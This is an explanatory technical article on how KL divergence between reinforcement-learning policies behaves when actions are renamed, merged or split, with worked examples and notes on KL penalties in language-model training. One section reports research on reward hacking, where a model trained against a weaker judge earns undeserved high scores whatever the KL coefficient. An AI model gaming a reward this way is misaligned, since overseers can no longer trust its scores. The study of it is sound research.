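# How KL divergence between policies changes when actions are described differently

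## KL divergence between policies and three ways of redescribing actions

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, researchers use it to measure how far the agent's behaviour has moved from some known behaviour, and often to keep the two close. Its value depends on what counts as an action. An engineer can describe the same behaviour by an email assistant as choosing among whole messages, among single words, or between sending and waiting. Renaming the actions one for one leaves the KL divergence unchanged, merging several actions into one never raises it, and splitting an action into more detailed ones never lowers it and can raise it without limit.

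### Policies and the divergence between them

A policy gives a probability distribution over actions for each situation. KL divergence measures how far a policy departs from a fixed reference policy, which for a language model is usually a frozen copy of the model that training started from (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026). *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) defines the divergence separately for each situation, so a single figure for a whole policy is a sum or an average over the situations it meets.

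In one situation, with a list of distinct actions a, the definition is

KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(a) × ln [ policy(a) / reference(a) ]

The KL divergence between a policy and a reference averages a log ratio over actions drawn from the policy. The ratio is the action's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats. Logarithms to base 2 give it in bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

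Suppose an assistant can reply "send" in wording A or wording B, or "wait" in either of two wordings. The reference policy assigns equal probability to these four actions, while the trained policy assigns the highest probability to "send" in wording A.

| Action | Reference | Policy | ln (policy / reference) | Contribution in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| send-A | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.875 | 0.525 |
| send-B | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.223 | −0.045 |
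| wait-A | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.916 | −0.092 |
| wait-B | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.916 | −0.092 |

Before rounding, the contributions add up to 0.297 nats. The negative rows are actions that the policy takes less often than the reference does. Nobody can sum over every response a language model might give, so in practice KL divergence has to be estimated. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on training language models describes the usual shortcut, which is to sample responses from the policy, score them under both models, and average the difference in log-probability. The negative rows matter here because a single draw of wait-A would give −0.916, so a small sample can produce a negative estimate even though KL divergence is never negative.

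Because the reference is uniform, we can quickly check this value. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, show that the KL divergence from a uniform distribution equals the logarithm of the number of actions minus the entropy (the spread) of the policy. Here that is 1.386 − 1.089 = 0.297, which matches. So no policy over these four actions can diverge from this reference by more than 1.386 nats, and a policy that always chose send-A would reach that maximum. With a uniform reference over a thousand actions, the maximum would be 6.9 nats.

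KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Polyanskiy and Wu compare a fair coin with one that always lands heads. If the fair coin is the policy and comes first, with the other coin as the reference, the divergence is infinite. Reversing the order gives one bit. Sources also name the two orders inconsistently. *Probe with Participation Trophies* calls the version with the policy first "forward" KL, while Lambert calls it "reverse" KL, so it is safer to check the formula when comparing figures.

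The KL divergence in the coin example is infinite because the two distributions differ in support, the set of actions to which a distribution gives positive probability. If the policy takes an action that the reference never takes, the ratio has zero in the denominator and the divergence is infinite, however rare the action. For example, it would be infinite if the assistant gained a fifth action, "delete", with probability 0.001 under the policy and zero under the reference. If the policy instead drops an action that the reference takes, the divergence stays finite, because an action with zero probability under the policy adds nothing to the sum.

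KL divergence between language models is rarely infinite, because the models usually give every token (a word or piece of a word) some probability, though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. The divergence can still be large. For example, an action with probability 0.1 under the policy and one in a million under the reference contributes 1.15 nats by itself. *CARE-RFT* (2026) criticizes KL penalties because the penalty on a token grows without bound as its reference probability approaches zero, even though unlikely tokens may lead a model to new ways of reasoning.

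Some actions vary continuously, such as the steering angle of a car. The policy then has a probability density p(x), the reference a density q(x), and an integral replaces the sum:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = ∫ p(x) ln [ p(x) / q(x) ] dx

When both policies are Gaussians (bell curves) of the same width, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance. A policy that steers one standard deviation to the left of the reference, with the same spread, is therefore 0.5 nats away. The KL divergence between two densities can also be infinite even when they have the same support. Polyanskiy and Wu give the example of a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than a Gaussian does, measured against a Gaussian reference. They add that whenever the divergence is infinite, one can choose finer and finer sets of bins for the actions so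 that the KL divergence between the binned distributions grows without bound. Each set of bins is a different description of the same two policies.

### One-to-one changes, merging and refinement

What a redescription does to KL depends on the map that takes each detailed action to its new description.

In a one-to-one change, each old action corresponds to exactly one new action, and the old action can be recovered from the new one. Converting thermostat settings from Celsius to Fahrenheit without rounding is one such change. In the example, an engineer might replace the four labels with the numbers 1 to 4. Each number has the same two probabilities as the action it replaces, so the ratios in the table don't change and the KL divergence is still 0.297 nats.

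Merging, or coarse-graining, maps several detailed actions to one. The detailed actions that end up together form a class, or fibre of the map. If the assistant's log records only "send" or "wait", then send-A and send-B form one class and the two ways of waiting form the other. Adding up the probabilities within each class gives the induced distribution, or pushforward. For the policy it is 0.8 for send and 0.2 for wait, and for the reference it is 0.5 for each. The KL divergence between the induced distributions is 0.193 nats, which is lower than before because differences in wording no longer count.

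Classes in real systems can be very large. In *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, Song and Zhu (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter language model to choose which of several safety tests to run next. The model answers in text and a parser extracts the chosen test, so all responses that name the same test form a class. Only seven choices are permitted from any starting point. Song and Zhu estimated the induced distributions of both the trained model and the reference by drawing 4,096 responses from each starting point and counting how many fell into each class, which did not require the probability of any individual response.

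Refinement reverses merging by splitting one action into several that differ in some detail, as when the café till begins to record cup size. The coarse probabilities do not determine the detailed ones. If a policy sends with probability 0.8, for example, that could split into 0.6 and 0.2 or into two equal halves. The effect on KL therefore depends on how the policy and the reference each divide an action's probability among its detailed versions. If the proportions match for every action the policy uses, KL stays the same. If they differ for any of those actions, KL rises, and it becomes infinite if the policy gives positive probability to a detailed action that the reference never takes.

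The data processing inequality underlies all of these results. Passing two distributions through the same map or noisy channel cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Polyanskiy and Wu prove this and show that a one-to-one map leaves the divergence unchanged. Their intuition is that two distributions are easier to tell apart with full data than with partial data. The inequality also implies that describing actions in more detail cannot decrease the divergence, since merging the detailed actions recovers the coarse description.

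The "noisy channel" can also be the environment that turns actions into outcomes, a case that matters for safety. In the LessWrong question *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, the poster observes that training methods limit the change in a model's distribution over actions, when we want to limit the change in its distribution over outcomes. By the inequality, if the policy and the reference act in the same environment, the divergence between their outcomes cannot exceed the divergence between their actions. A small KL over actions therefore guarantees a small KL over outcomes, while a large KL over actions may reflect only differences in wording.

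The cap is weaker protection than it sounds, because KL doesn't depend on how much harm an action could do. Raising an action's probability from 0.5 to 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.693 nats, whether the action is placing a comma or deleting a database. A reply to the same post makes the related criticism that the KL term mostly keeps sentences natural, and that a model can still exploit a flawed reward in long, beautiful paragraphs. The reply offers this as an intuition, without a measurement.

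### The KL penalty in training

A KL penalty puts the divergence into the training objective. The agent learns to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the coefficient β sets the price of each nat. Suppose the assistant earns 1 for sending and 0 for waiting, and β is 0.1. The policy in the table has an expected reward of 0.8 and pays a penalty of 0.030, for a score of 0.770. If the engineer measures KL on the merged actions, the same behaviour scores 0.781. At β = 0 only the expected reward remains. The coefficient may stay fixed or adapt as training proceeds.

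*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to work on optimal control from 2005 and 2007, and its use in fine-tuning language models to Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. Lambert dates its use in dialogue agents to 2017 and in dialogue training through offline reinforcement learning to 2020. Offline methods learn from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try new actions, so a penalty that keeps the policy near the recorded behaviour stops it from relying on guesses about actions the data do not cover.

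Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for the KL penalty: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Engineers must still decide whether an action is the whole response or the next token. Brown and colleagues describe both options and show that the total KL is the same when training does not discount later steps.

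### Use of KL penalties in 2025 and 2026

The penalty remains part of the textbook recipe for training on human preferences, but it has become less common where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes the language model of that name, reports removing the penalty from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, lists a KL coefficient of 0.0. Lambert, one of its co-authors, reports that a small penalty had made training collapses less severe but had also lowered the reward. Lambert also reports that the recipe for Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 has no KL penalty and no reference policy. Developers of such agents now worry more about drift between the model they are updating and the copy that generates the samples, which they control by other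 means.

Experiments give some support to both sides. *CARE-RFT* found larger gains on a mathematics benchmark without the penalty, but found that the penalty preserved factual accuracy and the match between a model's confidence and its correctness. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested whether the penalty prevents reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores for answers that do not deserve them. The experimenters trained an eight-billion-parameter model against a weaker judge model, using penalty coefficients of 0 (their default), 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking in every case. This is direct evidence against the standard argument for the penalty, though it concerns one judge and one starting model.

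*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) provides some of the evidence in favour of the penalty. It ran GRPO, a common algorithm, with a penalty coefficient of 0.04. When the coefficient was zero and the reward was sparse and arrived only at the end, training collapsed and the error grew. The penalty measured the distance from the policy that had just generated the samples, so the result supports limiting each update more than it supports keeping the policy close to the original model.

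Researchers also still use and redesign penalties tied to a reference model. Song and Zhu used a penalty coefficient of 0.375 in their main experiments in November 2026 and repeated the training with seven other values. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a penalty that compares the two models only on their correct responses and puts the reference model first in the KL formula.

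KL can still be used as a measurement when the coefficient is zero. Lambert shows a run on the open model OLMo-2-7B with β = 0 in which the divergence from the reference was still logged. Over about a million training episodes, the reward climbed while the KL rose and then fluctuated, which Lambert considers a healthy pattern. A very large value usually means there is a bug or the model is broken. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that the divergence between a fine-tuned model and its base model, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets of what it could do before. Lambert quotes an R² of 0.96 for this fit, meaning that the KL accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The KL formula used here puts the base model first.

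## Testing for a one-to-one change, which leaves KL unchanged

When a new description of the actions is one-to-one with the old one, every KL figure, KL limit and penalty coefficient still applies without recalculation, so it makes sense to test for this case first. The test is simple for names and labels. Continuous actions need more care, because changing the units alters the probability densities and because software often changes the policy along with the units.

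### Proofs for discrete actions and for densities

Call the map f, so that an old action a becomes the new action b = f(a). With discrete actions, b has exactly the probability that a had, both under the policy and under the reference. The KL divergence in the new description is a sum over b. Since each b comes from exactly one a, we can run the same sum over a instead:

Σ over b of policy_new(b) × ln [ policy_new(b) / reference_new(b) ] = Σ over a of policy(a) × ln [ policy(a) / reference(a) ]

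The two sums contain the same terms, perhaps in a different order, so they are equal.

A density needs a second proof because it gives probability per unit of length, and a map can stretch or compress length. Let x become y = f(x), where f is smooth and invertible, and let s(x) be the absolute value of its slope at x. A short interval of width dx around x turns into an interval of width s(x) dx around y, which must hold the same probability as before. Both densities are therefore divided by the local stretching:

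p_new(y) = p(x) / s(x)  and  q_new(y) = q(x) / s(x)

In the ratio p_new(y) / q_new(y) the factor s(x) cancels, which leaves p(x) / q(x). The weight in front of the logarithm doesn't change either, because p_new(y) dy = p(x) dx. Substituting both into the integral gives

∫ p_new(y) ln [ p_new(y) / q_new(y) ] dy = ∫ p(x) ln [ p(x) / q(x) ] dx

JoramSoch (2020), in *Invariance of the Kullback-Leibler divergence under parameter transformation*, writes out these steps for affine maps, which multiply by one constant and add another. The same steps work when the amount of stretching varies from point to point, because at each point it is the same for both densities. For actions with several dimensions, s(x) is the absolute value of the determinant of the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives), which measures how much the map stretches volume near x.

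Only the density formula requires a smooth map. A map that cuts the number line into pieces and swaps them also leaves KL unchanged, even though it has no slope at the cuts. By the data processing inequality, applying f cannot raise the divergence, and applying the inverse of f to the result cannot raise it either. Since the inverse restores the original divergence, neither step can have lowered it. Polyanskiy and Wu use the same argument for mutual information, which is a KL divergence.

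### A Gaussian policy, rescaled and squashed

Suppose a robot's policy draws a motor command u from N(0.5, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and variance 1, and the reference policy draws from N(0, 1). For Gaussians of equal variance, the KL divergence is the squared difference in means divided by twice the variance, which here is 0.5² / 2 = 0.125 nats. Multiplying every action by 10 changes the distributions to N(5, 100) and N(0, 100), and the divergence is still 5² / 200 = 0.125 nats.

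Real motors accept a limited range of commands, while a Gaussian can produce any number. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, handled this by passing each Gaussian sample through tanh, an S-shaped function that maps the whole number line one-to-one onto the interval between −1 and 1. Their algorithm needs the density of the squashed action a = tanh(u), so they corrected the Gaussian density for the stretching:

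ln density(a) = ln density(u) − ln (1 − tanh²(u))

1 − tanh²(u) is the slope of tanh at u, and an action with several dimensions needs one such correction for each dimension. The table shows how both changes affect the command u = 1.

| Description | Value of the action | Policy density | Reference density | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 1 | 0.352 | 0.242 | 1.455 |
| multiplied by 10 | 10 | 0.0352 | 0.0242 | 1.455 |
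| after tanh | 0.762 | 0.838 | 0.576 | 1.455 |

The densities vary by a factor of more than twenty, but the ratio stays at 1.455 and its logarithm at 0.375. The ratio for every other command also stays the same, so the average of the logarithm over the policy is 0.125 nats in all three rows.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) point out this cancellation in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, for which they trained more than 250,000 agents to control simulated bodies. KL subtracts two log-densities at the same sample, so the two tanh corrections cancel. An engineer can therefore compute the KL penalty before squashing, with the ordinary Gaussian formula. The correction also drops out of the usual policy-gradient losses, because for a given action it doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. The one exception Andrychowicz and colleagues identify is an entropy bonus,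 which must include the correction.

### What to check before carrying a KL figure over

The same map must apply to the policy and the reference, but it can vary with the situation, because KL compares the two policies separately in each situation. For example, a battery charger's action can be expressed in kilowatts or as a fraction of the power available at that moment. The conversion changes from minute to minute, but both policies always share it, so the divergence is the same in either description.

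Both policies must use the same map. Suppose an engineer subtracts each policy's own mean from its commands and divides the result by that policy's own standard deviation. N(0.5, 1) and N(0, 1) both become N(0, 1), and the KL divergence falls from 0.125 to zero, although the robot's behaviour hasn't changed.

The map must also be one-to-one on the actions that either policy might take. Squaring a force merges each push with the equal pull, but this is harmless if both policies only push. If the policy only pushes but the reference also pulls, the divergence can change. For example, if the reference pushes or pulls with equal probability, and the strengths follow the same distribution in every case, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats before squaring. It is zero afterward because the two distributions become identical.

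An unchanged KL doesn't prove that a map is one-to-one. Polyanskiy and Wu give the example of a Gaussian policy and a Laplace reference (a distribution with a sharp peak and heavier tails), where the map discards the sign of the action. If both are centred on zero, each gives positive and negative values of the same size equal probability. The sign then carries no information about which policy produced the action, so discarding it leaves KL unchanged.

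A one-to-one change provably preserves the log ratio for each action, as well as the total KL. An engineer can therefore convert a few logged actions and compare their log ratios before and after. If even one differs by more than rounding error, something other than a one-to-one change has happened.

### Changes that look one-to-one and are not

The most common mistake is to convert only part of a policy. Suppose a team switches a robot's commands from centimetres to millimetres and multiplies the means by 10, but leaves the standard deviation of the noise at 1. The distributions are now N(5, 1) and N(0, 1), and the KL divergence is 5² / 2 = 12.5 nats, a hundred times the old value. The KL changed because these are new policies, so the result is consistent with the invariance. Converted back to centimetres, their noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, so the robot's movements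 are far less random. The check on single actions reveals the mistake, because the log ratio was 0.375 for the original command of 1 and is 37.5 for its counterpart at 10.

Learned normalisation can cause a similar problem. Some software rescales a network's outputs with constants that it keeps updating from data. If the constants change after the engineer has frozen the reference network, the same outputs stand for different commands. The KL divergence between the two networks' outputs is still correct, but the reference no longer behaves as it did when it was frozen. The same happens with discrete actions if someone reassigns the codes while the network that reads or emits them stays fixed.

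Another error is to correct only one of the two densities. In the example, the tanh correction averages 0.90 nats over the policy's commands. If the code uses the squashed density for the policy and the unsquashed density for the reference, it reports 1.02 nats instead of the true 0.125. With the roles reversed, it reports −0.77, which is impossible for a KL divergence. A clearly negative average over a large sample suggests this kind of bug.

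Finally, a map that is mathematically invertible can still lose information when a computer evaluates it. The tanh function is so flat near its ends that many different commands round to the same number. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(u) rounds to exactly 1 for every u above about 9, a value that a Gaussian with variance 1 almost never produces. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural-network training, this happens above about 3.5, and a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.5 falls above 3.5 or below −3.5 about 17% of the time. Rounding then merges those commands, as clipping (replacing every command beyond a limit with the limit itself) would.

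Rounding can also break the calculation instead of just making the result slightly low. If a program stores only the squashed action 1 and tries to recover u, it gets infinity. The correction term is also infinite, because it takes the logarithm of zero, and subtracting one infinity from another gives no usable number. Storing u itself and computing the KL divergence from it avoids this problem. If the motor receives the rounded command, the data processing inequality guarantees that the divergence computed from u is at least as large as the divergence between the distributions of rounded commands.

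### Why an entropy bonus depends on the coordinates

Many algorithms for continuous control reward randomness. Soft actor-critic, for instance, maximises the expected reward plus a coefficient times the policy's entropy, which encourages the agent to keep exploring. For a density, this is differential entropy, the average of −ln p(x) over actions drawn from the policy. The stretching factor cancels in KL, which contains a ratio of two densities, but not in differential entropy, which contains only one. The entropy after the map therefore equals the entropy before it plus the average logarithm of the stretching factor (*Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, 2026).

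| Description | KL in nats | Entropy of the reference | Entropy of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.125 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| multiplied by 10 | 0.125 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| after tanh | 0.125 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Multiplying by 10 adds ln 10, or 2.30 nats, to both entropies. Dividing by 10 would subtract the same amount and leave −0.88 nats, which is possible because differential entropy can be negative. In the last row, the two policies are equally random at first, but squashing leaves the reference more random than the policy because the policy's commands cluster towards the upper end of the range.

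The difference comes from an implicit reference distribution. As with a finite list of actions, an entropy bonus on a bounded range is a KL penalty with a uniform reference, because entropy equals the logarithm of the range's length minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution. The KL divergence would stay the same if the map transformed both the policy and that reference. But an algorithm that measures entropy after squashing compares the policy with a new uniform distribution on the interval from −1 to 1 instead of the transformed reference. An unbounded line has no uniform probability distribution. Polyanskiy and Wu define differential entropy there as minus the divergence from ordinary length, and length changes when the map stretches the line.

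Discrete actions don't have this problem under a one-to-one change. Renaming a thousand equally likely actions gives a thousand equally likely actions, so the uniform reference stays uniform and the entropy doesn't change.

A suitable squashing function makes the two measures agree. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (Thilges, Celik and colleagues, 2026) replaces tanh with an error function, another S-shaped curve, scaled so that its slope is proportional to the density of the paper's Gaussian reference process. This maps the Gaussian to the uniform distribution on the interval from −1 to 1. In the robot example, the reference would then have the maximum entropy, ln 2 = 0.693, and the policy would have 0.693 − 0.125 = 0.568. With this map, a bonus for entropy after squashing is the same as a KL penalty towards the Gaussian reference,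 apart from a constant.

### What the choice of coordinates does in training

Rescaling is often harmless when the entropy bonus has a fixed coefficient. It adds a constant to the entropy, and *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* notes that a constant leaves every entropy gradient unchanged. One exception is when the agent can end an episode early. The agent then collects the added constant at every step until the episode ends, so rescaling can make long episodes more or less attractive.

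The other exception is algorithms that adjust the coefficient to reach a target entropy. Suppose the target is 1 nat. In the original units, the entropy of the example's reference policy is above the target, so the algorithm would weaken the bonus. Dividing all actions by 10 lowers the entropy of the same behaviour to −0.88 nats, so the algorithm would strengthen it. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) gives the maximum entropy as n ln(2β) for n action dimensions that each run from −β to β. For an arm with seven joints, widening the range from ±1 to ±10 raises that maximum from 4.9 to 21.0 nats. The paper argues that researchers should test how performance responds to the range of the actions, as others have recommended for the scale of the reward.

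Squashing also changes the entropy gradients, which *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* derives for a Gaussian policy. Entropy before squashing doesn't depend on the Gaussian's mean and always rises as the noise widens. Entropy after squashing falls as the mean moves away from zero. For the policy N(0.5, 1), it falls by about 0.59 nats per unit of movement, so an entropy bonus measured after squashing pulls the mean back towards zero. Widening the reference N(0, 1) slightly would raise its entropy before tanh but lower it afterwards, because more commands would pile up near −1 and 1.

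Andrychowicz and colleagues see an advantage in using the entropy after squashing, because the correction term penalises extreme commands and so keeps the policy out of the flat ends of tanh, where gradients vanish. This is a reason to include the correction in an entropy bonus, but their experiment comparing ways of bounding the actions did not use entropy regularisation.

Sanokowski, Patil and Khadiv (2025, revised 2026) tested the choice directly in *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. They trained diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action over several denoising steps. Two versions ended with the same tanh, but one measured entropy before it and the other after it. A third version used Beta distributions, which stay inside a bounded range and need no tanh. They ran each version with three entropy targets on five simulated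 control tasks, using four random seeds, for 180 runs in total.

With entropy measured before squashing, the average return across tasks was 584.9 at one target and 583.7 at another. The Beta policies reached 564.2 and 561.4 at the same targets. Sanokowski and colleagues describe the version that measures entropy after squashing as "substantially less robust" over the targets they tried, particularly on a swimming task and on a swing-up task with sparse rewards.

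The Beta policies are a different family of distributions, so the gap of about 20 points doesn't measure the effect of moving the entropy term. The relevant evidence is the weaker robustness of the second tanh version, though Sanokowski and colleagues caution that its cause is unclear. They added the tanh correction to the policy's objective, the estimates of future reward and the automatic adjustment of the coefficient together. The result shows that the coordinates of an entropy term can matter a great deal in practice, but not that measuring entropy before squashing is better for other algorithms.

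The experiment's two tanh versions needed different ranges of entropy targets because the tanh correction shifts the entropy estimate. But both used the same limit of 0.08, without conversion, on the KL divergence between successive policies, summed over the denoising steps.

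## Calculating how much KL is lost when actions are merged

Merging actions into classes leaves only the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of class. The amount lost measures how differently the policies choose among the actions within each class. The chain rule gives both amounts exactly, and the data processing inequality follows from it.

### The chain rule

Let c be the class that contains the detailed action a. We can treat a policy as picking a class first and then a member of that class, so that policy(a) = policy(c) × policy(a | c). The last factor is the probability of a among the actions that the policy takes in class c. The reference factors in the same way, which turns the log ratio into a sum:

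ln [ policy(a) / reference(a) ] = ln [ policy(c) / reference(c) ] + ln [ policy(a | c) / reference(a | c) ]

Averaging both sides over actions drawn from the policy gives the chain rule:

detailed KL = coarse KL + Σ over c of policy(c) × KL( policy(· | c) ‖ reference(· | c) )

The sum on the right is the within-class KL, and it is exactly what merging removes. For the email assistant with two wordings of "send" and two of "wait", the calculation looks like this:

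| Class | Policy | Reference | Contribution to coarse KL | Policy's split by wording | Reference's split | KL inside the class | Times policy(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| send | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.376 | 75% / 25% | 50% / 50% | 0.131 | 0.105 |
| wait | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.183 | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 |

The coarse KL is 0.193 nats and the within-class KL is 0.105 nats, which add up to the original 0.297 nats, up to rounding. About a third of the measured divergence came from a preference for one wording of "send".

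The weights are the policy's class probabilities, not the reference's. If the assistant had split its probability of waiting 75 to 25 and its probability of sending evenly, merging would have removed only 0.2 × 0.131 = 0.026 nats. A moderate difference inside a class that the policy rarely uses therefore adds little to the KL.

An engineer can also merge actions two at a time and add up the losses. Leinster (2017), in *A short characterization of relative entropy*, notes that the full chain rule follows from the case in which one action splits in two, provided that relabelling the actions does not change the divergence. Here, merging the two ways of sending loses 0.105 nats, and merging the two ways of waiting loses nothing. Merging "send" with "wait" then loses the remaining 0.193 nats, because two policies cannot differ when only one action is available.

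The loss also equals the conditional divergence when actions are continuous. Ghurye (1968) proved this in general in *Information and Sufficient Sub-fields*, extending a more limited result by Kullback and Leibler. For the robot policy N(0.5, 1) and its reference N(0, 1), recording only the sign of the command lowers the KL divergence from 0.125 nats to 0.075. Recording which of four bins the command falls in, with cuts at −1, 0 and 1, lowers it only to 0.108 nats. Ghurye also gives a direct proof that the KL divergence between two densities is the supremum (least upper bound) of the binned divergences over all finite sets of bins, so a fine enough set makes the loss arbitrarily small.

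In large systems, nobody can list all the members of a class, but we can still estimate the within-class KL by subtracting the coarse KL from the detailed KL. The model's log-probabilities give an estimate of the detailed KL, and counts of the coarse actions, like those Song and Zhu collected, give an estimate of the coarse KL.

### From the chain rule to the data processing inequality

Applying the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1 to x = reference(a) / policy(a) and averaging over the policy's actions shows that a KL divergence is never negative. The within-class KL is an average of KL divergences, so it is never negative either. The coarse KL therefore never exceeds the detailed KL, which is the data processing inequality for merging.

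This holds for the average but not for every action. Merging raises the log ratio of send-B from −0.223 to 0.470, because send-B takes on the ratio of its whole class. An estimate from a few samples can therefore be higher after merging, even if the code is correct.

A noisy channel needs one more step. It turns each action into a random output, with probabilities that depend only on the action. Polyanskiy and Wu apply the chain rule to pairs of an action and its output, and they split the KL over pairs in two ways. Given the action, the output has the same distribution whichever policy acted, so the KL over pairs equals the KL over actions. Splitting by output instead gives

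KL over actions = KL over outputs + average KL between the two distributions over actions, given the output

The last term cannot be negative, so the channel cannot raise the KL.

For example, if the assistant's log swaps "send" and "wait" in 10% of entries, the policy's logged rate of sending falls from 0.8 to 0.74, while the reference's stays at 0.5. The KL divergence falls from 0.193 to 0.120 nats. The lost 0.073 nats comes from the difference between the two policies' probabilities for the true action given the logged one. A logged "wait" was really a "send" with probability 0.31 under the policy and 0.10 under the reference.

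Both policies must pass through the same channel, and some common filters break this condition. If a filter blocks send-B and the assistant redraws until it gets an allowed action, each policy spreads the blocked probability over the other actions in proportion to the probabilities it already gave them. The policy's probabilities become 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, the reference's become one third each, and the KL divergence rises from 0.297 to 0.363 nats. A filter that replaces every send-B with wait-A applies the same map to both policies, and it lowers the KL to 0.280. ICLR Blogposts' *Bridging the Data Processing Inequality and Function-Space Variational Inference* similarly notes that two people who start with different beliefs and see the same evidence can end up further apart, because Bayes' rule transforms each person's beliefs differently.

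The inequality can also give an upper bound on a KL divergence that would be hard to calculate. In best-of-n sampling, a system draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives an upper bound for this method from the data processing inequality, using exponential random variables. The argument is easier to follow with uniform ones. If the responses are ranked by reward, with ties broken in a fixed order, one map can turn a uniform random number into a draw from the reference, with higher numbers giving higher-ranked responses. The same map turns the largest of n uniform numbers into the best-of-n response. The KL divergence between the largest number and a single uniform number is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the reference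 is at most this amount.

For best-of-4 sampling, the KL from the reference is at most 0.636 nats. If the reference has only two responses, one good and one bad, each with probability 0.5, best-of-4 picks the good one 93.75% of the time, so the actual KL is 0.459 nats.

### When merging loses nothing, and when it loses everything

Merging loses no KL exactly when the policy and the reference split probability in the same proportions within every class that the policy uses. Classes that the policy never uses have zero weight, so the reference's proportions there don't matter. The article in ICLR Blogposts shows that this is equivalent to the ratio of the two probabilities being constant within each class, which is easier to check. The two ways of waiting both have a log ratio of −0.916, so merging them loses no KL. The two ways of sending have log ratios of 0.875 and −0.223, so merging them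 loses some.

In this case, statisticians call the coarse action sufficient for telling the two policies apart. An observer who knows the class learns nothing more from the detail about which policy acted. Polyanskiy and Wu state this equivalence for a finite coarse KL. If the coarse KL is infinite, the detailed KL is infinite too, so we can't conclude from their equality that the detail adds no evidence.

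The number of heads in a series of coin flips is a standard example of a sufficient statistic. Suppose the assistant answers each of ten emails independently, with probability 0.8 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference. Over the 1,024 possible sequences, the KL divergence between the two is 10 × 0.193 = 1.93 nats. Recording only the number of emails answered reduces the possible outcomes to 11, but the divergence is still 1.93 nats because each policy gives equal probability to all sequences with the same count.

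The Gaussian policy and Laplace reference, both centred on zero, are a continuous example of sufficiency. If the Gaussian has variance 1 and the Laplace density is ½ exp(−|x|), the KL divergence is 0.072 nats both before and after taking the absolute value. This equality depends on both distributions being symmetric about zero. If the Gaussian's centre moves to 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.170 nats, and taking the absolute value reduces it by 0.111 nats.

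At the opposite extreme, the two policies agree on the probability of each class and differ only within classes. Suppose the assistant sends half the time, as the reference does, but always uses wording A for both sending and waiting. Its detailed KL is ln 2 = 0.693 nats and its coarse KL is zero. ICLR Blogposts describes the same situation for probability distributions over a neural network's parameters, where a class contains all the settings that give identical predictions. If the output doesn't depend on the parameters, all settings fall into one class. The article calls any KL divergence between the two distributions "superfluous" in this case because it has no effect on predictions.

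### What a limit on KL guarantees about coarser events

A limit on the detailed KL also limits every coarser KL, and so the probability of any event that the detailed actions define. To see how, merge all the actions into two classes, those that count as the event and those that don't. If the event has probability p under the policy and q under the reference, Polyanskiy and Wu obtain

p ln (p / q) + (1 − p) ln [ (1 − p) / (1 − q) ] ≤ detailed KL

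Suppose the reference deletes a mailbox with probability 0.1% and the detailed KL is at most 0.1 nats. With q = 0.001, the left side is 0.098 at p = 0.037 and 0.102 at p = 0.038. The policy can therefore delete the mailbox with a probability of about 3.7% at most. The same calculation gives the ceilings for other cases:

| Probability under the reference | KL at most 0.01 | KL at most 0.1 | KL at most 1 |
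|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 25.7% | 68.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 8.1% | 35.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 22.1% |
| one in a million | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% |

The ceiling allows a very large relative increase for rare events. With a limit of 0.1 nats, an event with a probability of one in a million can become almost 12,000 times as likely. The KL alone can't give a lower ceiling, because a policy can reach this one by raising the probability of every action in the event by the same factor and lowering all others by a common factor. The two policies then have the same conditional probabilities within the event and outside it, so the KL over detailed actions equals the KL over whether the event occurs.

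A policy can also lose a useful behavior while staying within the limit. Removing an event of reference probability q produces a KL divergence of only −ln(1 − q) nats if the other probabilities grow in proportion. An assistant that used to ask for confirmation 9% of the time could stop asking with a divergence of 0.094 nats.

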